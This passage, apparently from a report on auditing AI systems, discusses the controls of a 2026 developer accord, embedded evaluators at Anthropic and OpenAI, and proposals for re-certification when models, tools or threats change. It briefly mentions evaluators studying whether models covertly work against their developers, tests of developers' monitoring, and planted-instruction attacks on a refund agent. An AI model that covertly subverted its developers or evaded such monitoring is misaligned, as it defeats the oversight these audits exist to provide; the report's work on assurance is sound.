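The accord names no common auditor and no testing method. In *Schellman CEO*, an opinion article for Fortune, Avani Desai (2026) objects that the accord doesn't define who qualifies as an assessor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could then keep the same promise with audits of very different rigour. Desai is the chief executive of Schellman, which sells audits of this kind, so stricter rules on who may audit could bring it business, but Business Standard's account of the accord's text supports part of her criticism. She recommends disclosing business ties before the work begins and stating in the report what the auditor left out.

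CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that officials and the signatories set deadlines on 3 December 2026. The companies agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. They will also aim to have a board committee review compliance by the January date. These deadlines are for setting up the controls, and none of them specifies how often the auditor must repeat the work. The accord also provides no certificate that an auditor could withdraw, so the consequence of a bad finding depends on the company's board.

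For businesses that deploy AI agents, Desai points to a more specific voluntary scheme that combines SOC 2, an established examination of a company's internal controls, with AIUC-1, a certification for AI agents that includes technical retesting every quarter. A quarter happens to be close to the best interval for the refund agent under the invented costs used earlier.

### Evaluators inside the developers

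Anthropic and OpenAI also promised in September 2026 to admit *embedded evaluators*, outsiders who work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. The two companies' programmes have developed differently.

On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, had started to receive such access. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and access to internal tools broadly comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. It also reports that METR may publish without prior approval, though Anthropic can redact some information, such as customer data and certain details of model architecture. Anthropic also requires its evaluators to hold no equity in the company. It still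 selects them and grants their access, so the arrangement depends on its continued consent.

OpenAI's programme is narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four assessors, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks. METR examines misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, and will also test the company's monitoring. Apollo Research investigates whether models covertly work against their developers' intentions. Transluce reviews OpenAI's own alignment tests for gaps. Goodfire analyses the internal workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks Goodfire's task looks much like contract work.

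Critics say this is not the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of a safety research group, objects that only two of the assessors seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

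The publication terms are more favourable to the assessors. Apollo's terms, which Mowshowitz quotes, allow OpenAI to request the removal of confidential information, but not of a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell its team only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, so readers can at least see where evidence is missing. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right to describe its own restrictions "meta-transparency".

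So far, a retailer that rents a model would gain little from either programme. An evaluator inside a provider could in principle determine whether an identifier still refers to the same weights, filters and server settings, which outsiders can't do. None of the four tasks at OpenAI includes this check. They cover how models behave in training and internal use, and whether the company's tests and safeguards would detect misbehaviour.

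### What assessors and engineers say about change

In a study led from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, Brecker and her colleagues asked people who build and assess AI systems how change affects their work. They held 25 interviews with 26 experts between August and November 2022. Fourteen were engineers, data scientists and consultants from industry, eight were researchers and only four were assessors. The team coded 529 passages from the transcripts, grouped them into categories and compared the categories across interviews, a method known as grounded theory. They identified eight difficulties, which fall into three groups.

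The first group of difficulties concerns the examination itself. Assessors can't easily tell a desired change from an undesired one, foresee changes in the outside world or explain what a system has learned since the last visit. One auditor said that between measurements, one can only watch the input data. The interviewees knew of monitoring tools but found them immature and in some cases so expensive that the AI system would no longer pay for itself. The tools also tended to detect a deviation only after it had occurred, and most covered only part of a system.

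Three further difficulties limit how far anyone can trust a result. Rare cases may appear only after certification. One system that inferred illnesses from how people walked did well in testing, until it was used on a patient whose rare disease produced an unfamiliar gait. The developers at first suspected a faulty sensor. A system can also relearn a bias that its developers removed, and employees who review its decisions may miss this because the decisions resemble past ones. Finally, a result may not carry over to another region or customer. Interviewees said that attempts to extend a system often failed and that developers had to restore the old version.

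Brecker and colleagues conclude that no fixed validity period for certificates suits all AI systems. They also reject the common rule that a certificate remains valid while the system is unchanged, because users and data change too. They recommend setting each system's period according to how fast its data change and how much harm an error would do. For systems that learn in operation, they call for continuous reassessment.

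Their own interviews show why that is hard to carry out. Assessors often have to reassess the entire system after a small update because they can't tell which parts it has affected. Many firms would rather accept declining performance than pay for this. Under the inspection model, that choice makes sense when errors do little damage, as with a machine that sorts tomatoes by colour, but not when the losses fall on other people, as with hiring or credit. Waiting can also be expensive for the firm. Brecker and colleagues cite the property company Zillow, whose pricing model failed to follow the market. Zillow noticed late, lost $304 million and closed the business that relied on the model.

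The interviews also showed that change-triggered rules can favour firms that leave outdated models in place, since updating a model may lead to a new assessment. Organisations often avoid retraining a model for fear of undesirable changes, and assessors tend to accept static systems more readily than learning ones. The AI Act's exemption for changes described in advance reduces this problem, but only for changes a provider can predict.

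The study provides only thin evidence about assessors. It identifies difficulties but can't show how common they are. Four people can't represent a profession, most of the interviewees worked in Europe, and the interviews ended just before ChatGPT was released. The examples mostly concern models that a firm trains and controls itself, so the study barely covers version drift in rented models.

### The money and staff an audit takes

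The interviewees complained about cost, but the study gives no prices, and few firm figures exist elsewhere. In 2021, the European Commission's proposal for the AI Act estimated that verification would cost the supplier of an average high-risk system €3,000 to €7,500, for a system worth about €170,000. That estimate was a forecast rather than a survey of actual audits, and it predates the wide use of agents built on language models. If an audit of the refund agent cost $7,500 instead of the assumed $50,000, the best interval between audits under the earlier assumptions would fall from 100 days to about five weeks.

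The embedded evaluations give a better idea of how many staff a deep examination needs. Apollo has assigned six people to OpenAI for four months, or two person-years of work if they are there full-time. The team will examine only four claims about subversion by models. Transluce's pilot lasts six weeks, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. A four-month examination could not be repeated every quarter without a second team. Assessors could repeat a fixed set of tests much more often, but those tests would cover less.

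### What each regime restores

The regimes differ most in which part of the guarantee they leave out.

| Regime | Bounded behaviour | Continuity | Independent judgement | Permission to rely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with a notified body | Assessed at issue and renewal | Provider must report relevant changes | Yes | Yes, for up to four or five years |
| EU AI Act, self-assessed | Monitored by the provider | Depends on the provider's records | No | Only as far as customers trust the provider |
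| New York City | Measured yearly, with no ceiling | No | Yes | No, because there is no verdict |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Not certified | Procedures for handling change | Yes | For the organisation's procedures only |
| ETSI, third-party route | Measured repeatedly | For changes that the evidence captures | Partly, since the operator chooses the metrics | If someone can revoke the certificate promptly |
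| Embedded evaluators | Studied for selected models | Possible, but not among OpenAI's announced tasks | Largely, within the access granted | No certificate |

Few checks are both independent and frequent. Notified bodies and ISO certifiers are independent of the provider, but they visit at long intervals or examine procedures. Monitoring under Article 72 of the AI Act can run every day, but the provider does it. ETSI's third-party route is the clearest attempt to combine independence with frequency. It could renew a bank's permission to rely on the refund agent if the auditor had approved the metrics and the bank learned of a revocation before the next payment. The Act's public database will list the expiry dates of notified bodies' certificates, but an entry there does not block a payment the way a browser blocks a connection to a website whose certificate has expired.

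The requirements in the table are weakest on continuity for businesses that rent a model. Article 53 of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to keep their documentation up to date for the businesses that build on them, but it sets no deadline for announcing a change, and the providers' own notice periods don't cover version drift. A retailer could therefore meet every requirement in the table without knowing which model configuration answered its customers on a given day.

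## Proposals that tie re-auditing to change

Fixed audit schedules do not follow when AI systems change, so some researchers propose that a change should trigger a new audit or end the certification immediately. ETSI's specification already includes such triggers. Other proposals specify in more detail what counts as a change, how much of the earlier evidence remains valid, and what the system may do until the new audit is complete.

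### A certification that can lose its status

Some of what an auditor examines at an AI developer changes slowly and some changes daily, so Brundage and colleagues propose matching the frequency of assessment to the speed of change. Auditors would examine governance, safety culture and incident response in depth once or twice a year. A training run, a new release or a serious incident would trigger its own review. Software would continuously monitor whatever changes fastest, such as the system's behaviour in service, its configuration and the way people use it. The software would raise an alert when the system departed from its certified parameters.

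Under what Brundage and colleagues call *live certification*, a certification can also change status between audits. Each certification lists the assumptions it rests on, such as the model version, the safety configuration and how users reach the system, and sets criteria for what counts as a material change. The list is kept up to date. After a material change, the certification carries a warning or drops to a lower status until a review is complete.

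If the refund agent had run on Gemini 3.7 Flash under a live certification, the warning could have appeared on 8 October, the day Google redirected the identifier, instead of at the audit the following March. A warning alone would not stop refunds, so the retailer and its bank would have to agree in advance on what the agent may do under a downgraded certification. For example, they could let it pay no more than €20 until the review is finished.

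Other industries already tie approval to change. In aviation, for example, a company must apply to amend its approval if changes mean that it no longer meets the requirements. Brundage and colleagues expect AI to be harder, because developers may update their systems far more often and behaviour can shift gradually. They also acknowledge that there is no consensus on what should trigger re-certification. Financial auditors have materiality thresholds, which set how large an error must be to matter, but there is no agreed equivalent for changes in an AI model's capabilities.

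A threshold for re-auditing could be based on the effect of a change or on the change itself. Measuring the effect would mean repeating much of the audit, as under the AI Act's rule on substantial modifications. A new version number is easy to notice but a poor guide to behaviour, since Facchini's results for Claude Fable 5.1 changed considerably under a single model name.

### How much evidence survives a change

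If every edit cancelled the whole certification, the retailer would need a new audit after correcting a spelling mistake in the agent's instructions. Srivastava tries to avoid this in R-BED by keeping a separate record for each piece of evidence. The record describes the configured system the assessor tested, gives a review date and lists the components the result depends on, each marked as critical, relevant or peripheral. When a component changes, someone classifies the change as patch, minor or major, and a table gives the default consequence for the evidence.

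| Dependency on the changed component | Patch | Minor change | Major change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Review | Retest | Invalid |
| Relevant | No effect | Review | Retest |
| Peripheral | No effect | No effect | Review |

"Review" means a person confirms that the evidence still holds. "Retest" means nobody may use the evidence for a new decision until someone reruns the test, although it can support the existing authorisation until a set deadline. Invalid evidence no longer supports its claim, which becomes unresolved. Whoever granted an authorisation must review that authorisation if it depends on evidence that is invalid or needs a retest. The register only shows that a decision is needed.

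Srivastava applies this table to his own version of the refund agent, which has four pieces of evidence.

| Evidence | Dependency on the model | After a patch to the prompt | After a major model change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A server blocks refunds above the limit | Critical | No effect | Invalid |
| Customers can reach only their own data | Relevant | No effect | Retest |
| Monitoring drill | Peripheral | No effect | Review |
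| Drill measuring the speed of detection | None | No effect | No effect |

After the prompt patch, the retailer only has to record the change. After the major model change, it has to repeat the tests of the refund limit and of access to customer data, and someone has to confirm the result of the monitoring drill.

These outcomes depend on how people classify the dependencies. The limit test forces requests for excessive refunds to see whether a server outside the model rejects them. Srivastava says this check works whatever the model produces, so a new model should hardly affect it. Yet his example treats the model as critical and discards the evidence when the model changes. The assessor's 299 conversations, however, test the agent's own decisions, so both the model and the instructions are critical, and even a patch to the instructions would require a review. If an employee carelessly listed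 the instructions as peripheral, the marketing team could make the agent more generous to loyal customers, call this a minor change, and leave the evidence untouched.

One of Srivastava's rules limits the damage from missing information by requiring a retest after any change larger than a patch when a record lists no dependencies. No rule covers an accumulation of small changes. If the instructions are a relevant dependency, a hundred successive patches to them have no effect on the evidence, even if little of the certified wording remains. He recommends that each organisation set its own limit on cumulative change.

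R-BED also schedules re-audits by calendar, at default intervals that depend on a monitoring tier. The tier reflects how severe and widespread the harm could be, how well the controls work, whether the evidence is current, and how quickly someone would detect a failure.

| Tier | Automatic check of signals | Human review | Retest of controls | Longest authorisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (highest priority) | Daily | Weekly | Monthly | 90 days |
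| 2 | Daily | Monthly | Quarterly | 180 days |
| 3 | Weekly | Quarterly | Every six months | 365 days |
| 4 | Monthly | Yearly | Yearly | 365 days |

An authorisation can be shorter and stricter than these defaults. The one in Srivastava's example expires after 30 days, or sooner if the version of the model, a tool or the authorisation service changes. Even a minor model update therefore cancels it, whereas under the table's defaults such an update requires only a retest of the most dependent evidence.

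R-BED is an untested specification. Srivastava invented the agent, its tests and all the counts, and he chose the dependencies to produce the results he had already published. He lists seven hypotheses for others to test, including whether teams can keep the records at an acceptable cost.

### Credentials that a change cancels

An organisation could ignore R-BED's register and keep the agent running. A stricter approach cuts off the agent's access automatically. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (Zhou, 2026) proposes a certificate that contains a cryptographic hash of the agent's tools. A hash is a short string that software calculates from data, and it changes if the data changes even slightly. When the agent requests access to the payment system, a verifier calculates the hash of its current tools and compares it with the one in the certificate. If they differ, the agent gets no access until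 a person or organisation authorises the new set of tools.

If the retailer adds the voucher tool, the hashes no longer match, and the agent can't issue vouchers or pay refunds until someone approves the addition. The basic version of the check takes about a tenth of a millisecond. In Zhou's tests with chains of 5 to 20 agents, the system detected all seven staged attacks without a false alarm.

The hash leaves out conversations, memories and user preferences, because otherwise every message would cancel the certificate. An agent that changes its behaviour by learning from past customers therefore keeps its access. The hash also covers only what the verifier can inspect, which is the source code for an open-source tool and the public description (name, version and request format) for a closed one. If the supplier of a closed tool rewrites its code without changing the description, the hash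 stays the same.

The certificate identifies the model only by its provider, name and version, so Zhou suggests two ways to detect a substituted model. One is hardware attestation, which would require the provider to supply a signed report from the processor on the software it is running. The other is replay, in which a verifier resends recorded inputs and compares the answers. If all 299 of 299 answers match, the same formula Zhou uses for trials without failures bounds the model's divergence from the declared one at just under 1%, with 95% confidence.

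Many models give varying answers to the same input, so replay works better for some than for others. Zhou found that this variability differed by a factor of 5.8 across nine models. Replay through the provider's own service also misses a substitute model that was already in place during the recording.

A tool can change after a model reads its description but before the agent uses it. If a payment tool switches from cents to euros in that interval, a request for 5,000 meant as €50 would pay €5,000. *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (2026) proposes a credential for each tool that covers its description, its identity and an expiry date, all taken from one snapshot of the tool catalogue. The software that runs the agent attaches the credential from the snapshot the model saw, not the latest one, so the receiving system can recognise a request based on an outdated description.

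Ganesan (2026), in *Agent Authenticator*, extends the fingerprint to the environment the agent runs in. In the cloud, a separate service holds the agent's keys and releases them only if a hardware-backed measurement of the environment matches the expected value. The agent's credential lasts for only one task, and the agent loses it sooner if a later measurement fails. Ganesan has not yet built a full implementation. For the refund agent, the measurement could cover the retailer's own software but not the rented model, which runs on the provider's servers.

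*AI Deployment Authorisation* (Saparning, 2026) proposes a signed certificate that contains a hash of the audit file, including the evidence and the decision. Anyone can use the hash to detect later tampering with the audit file, but not changes to the running system. The certificate can expire, and an authority can revoke it if the system changes beyond its approved scope, but only after someone has noticed the change.

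A matching fingerprint of the running system is good evidence that the parts it covers have not changed. It is not evidence about behaviour, because a manager can approve the voucher tool with one click and no test. The new credential would then be valid even though the agent's certified bound had never applied to vouchers.

### Certifying a process instead of a product

A system that has not changed can still become unsafe if attackers improve. *Certifying Ghosts* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2026) makes this argument about the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of digital products whose main obligations apply from December 2027. The Act requires a conformity assessment before a product goes on sale, and another only after a substantial modification. A week after the assessment, a new attack tool could make it easy to find an unknown flaw, but the Act would not require a new assessment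 because the product had not changed.

Mayoral-Vilches proposes a certificate showing that a product is enrolled in a continuous defensive process. AI agents under human supervision would keep attacking the product with current techniques, update the list of exploitable flaws and report those flaws for repair. Mayoral-Vilches also recommends reopening assessments when the threats change materially. He works for Alias Robotics, which develops such agents and could profit from a requirement to use them.

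This certificate stays true for longer because it covers less. The original certificate describes the product's security on one day, whereas the new one only shows that someone is looking for flaws and repairing them. An enrolled product can still be exploitable, for example during a repair or when attackers have a technique that the defending agents lack. The retailer's bank would learn that someone regularly tests the refund agent against planted instructions, but not that the agent pays fewer than 1 in 100 improper requests.

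Enrolment can also become an empty formality. The defending agents may fall behind the attackers, or the manufacturer may not repair the flaws that the agents find. Mayoral-Vilches acknowledges that the defending agents are another target for attackers and need their own assurance. The certificate would be more useful if it came with results, such as the number of unrepaired flaws and the age of the oldest. The bank could then set its own limit and stop accepting the agent's payments when the results exceed it.

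### Changes that nobody sees or reports

A change can trigger a re-audit only if it is visible and someone is obliged to report it. Saparning criticizes most governance proposals for assuming that firms will report their model updates. How far this objection applies to the refund agent depends on the kind of change.

| Change | Live certification | R-BED register | Credential with a fingerprint | Continuous defensive process |
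|---|---|---|---|---|
| The retailer adds the voucher tool | Responds if the retailer reports it | Responds if the retailer records it | Cuts off access automatically | Responds if the tests include vouchers |
| The provider announces a redirect to a new model | Responds if someone reads the notice | Responds if someone reads the notice | No response while the identifier stays the same | Responds if new flaws appear in tests |
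| The provider changes a filter without notice | Responds if a monitor raises an alarm | Responds if a monitor raises an alarm | No response without attestation by the provider | Responds if new flaws appear in tests |
| Customers start to claim for presents | Responds if a monitor raises an alarm | Responds if a monitor raises an alarm | No response | No response unless the tests include such claims |
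| Attackers discover a new technique | Responds after an incident | Responds after an incident | No response | Responds if the defenders know the technique |

Fingerprints work best for changes the deployer makes, because the agent loses access whether or not anyone reports the change, but someone must first have registered the agent. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, warn of "shadow agents", which employees set up with shared keys without the organisation's knowledge. Even a known agent may go unmonitored. *Toward Continuous Assurance for the Democratization of AI Agent Creation in Industry* (2026) describes an agent that employees built in the legal department of a large aerospace company. When asked, nobody could say how a failure would be discovered or who would be alerted.

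The objection is strongest for changes by the provider, which researchers on auditing may have given too little attention. In *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026) derived 43 audit requirements from 74 publications and put them to 128 practitioners. The practitioners' comments led to one addition, on external components and supply-chain dependencies.

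One response is to deter companies from hiding changes. Brundage and colleagues want companies to tell their auditors about upcoming changes. For the highest levels of assurance, they also suggest checking for withheld information by sampling logs at random, comparing public and private documents, and rewarding whistleblowers. If a company refuses access without good reason, the auditor should draw an adverse conclusion. These measures suit an auditor who works inside the provider. The retailer's assessor has no right to see the provider's logs, and Facchini found no public contract that guarantees a stable model. But an auditor inside the provider could publish a dated notice of every change, which would help all the businesses that rent the model.

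The retailer could also test for changes itself instead of depending on reports. An hourly fingerprint test of the model's outputs can reveal many unannounced changes, though not their cause or size. In R-BED's terms, the cautious response would be to treat any such change as major until someone has examined it.

Where neither reports nor tests are available, an assessor can at least record the gap. *Toward Continuous Assurance* presents a prototype auditor, built on a language model, that marks settings it can't inspect as unknown instead of assuming they are in order. It reached the expected verdict in all six test scenarios, but its developers also wrote the scenarios and the expected verdicts. Srivastava similarly treats the absence of signals from an unmonitored source as unresolved, never as evidence of safety. A retailer that followed this rule strictly would be honest about what it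 didn't know, but it could never confirm continuity for a rented model, so the bank would still lack permission to rely on the agent.

The most practical reply is to keep a scheduled audit as a backstop. The certification expires on a fixed date even if nothing has triggered a review, which limits how long an unseen change can go without scrutiny. The audit can also detect the combined effect of many patches or, if the assessor writes new test conversations, a new kind of customer. Most of these designs include some form of scheduled audit. Brundage and colleagues allow for certifications with a time limit, R-BED sets a maximum period, and Mayoral-Vilches accepts periodic revalidation as an alternative to constant monitoring.

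Scheduled audits can be less frequent when triggers work. If triggers caught three quarters of the refund agent's lapses immediately, scheduled audits would have to find only one lapse every four years. The square-root rule would then double the best interval from three months to six. But the retailer can't easily know what share its triggers catch, because it doesn't see the lapses they miss. It could estimate the share by counting how often a scheduled audit finds a lapse that no trigger had reported.

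### When triggered audits cost more

Triggered audits are cheapest when a system rarely changes and most of its changes matter. The retailer then pays for few audits that find nothing, and the lapses it can see are brief. When changes are frequent but harmless, quarterly audits are cheaper. At $50,000 per audit, eight harmless changes a year would cost the retailer $400,000 in triggered audits, compared with $384,000 for quarterly audits and the remaining harm combined. Brundage and colleagues accordingly warn auditors against over-reacting to changes.

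Credentials with fingerprints carry the greatest risk of needless interruptions, because fixing a typo in a tool's description can cancel them, just as adding a new power to spend money can. In Bharti's registry of tools, a small group of entries accounted for most of the changes. An agent that depends on one of those entries could lose its access repeatedly, and employees would have to handle its refunds each time until someone approved the new version.

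R-BED should cost less per change, since many patches require no action and others only need a person to read the record, but the organisation has to pay to keep the records up to date. A continuous defensive process costs money even when nothing changes. To limit the expense and the distracting alerts, *Toward Continuous Assurance* recommends light checks for informal office helpers and strict ones for agents that handle legal, financial or customer work.

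If every reported change leads to an expensive audit, the retailer may describe a major change as a patch or run an agent without registering it. Surapani and colleagues expect heavy procedures to lead people to hide their agents, so they recommend making registration easier than evasion. The retailer may also save up its edits for a single release. This can be sensible, because one audit covers them all and the agent stays stable between releases, but it is dangerous if the retailer holds back an urgent security repair to avoid the fee. A workable rule would let the repair take effect at once, under a lower refund limit, while the assessor tests it.
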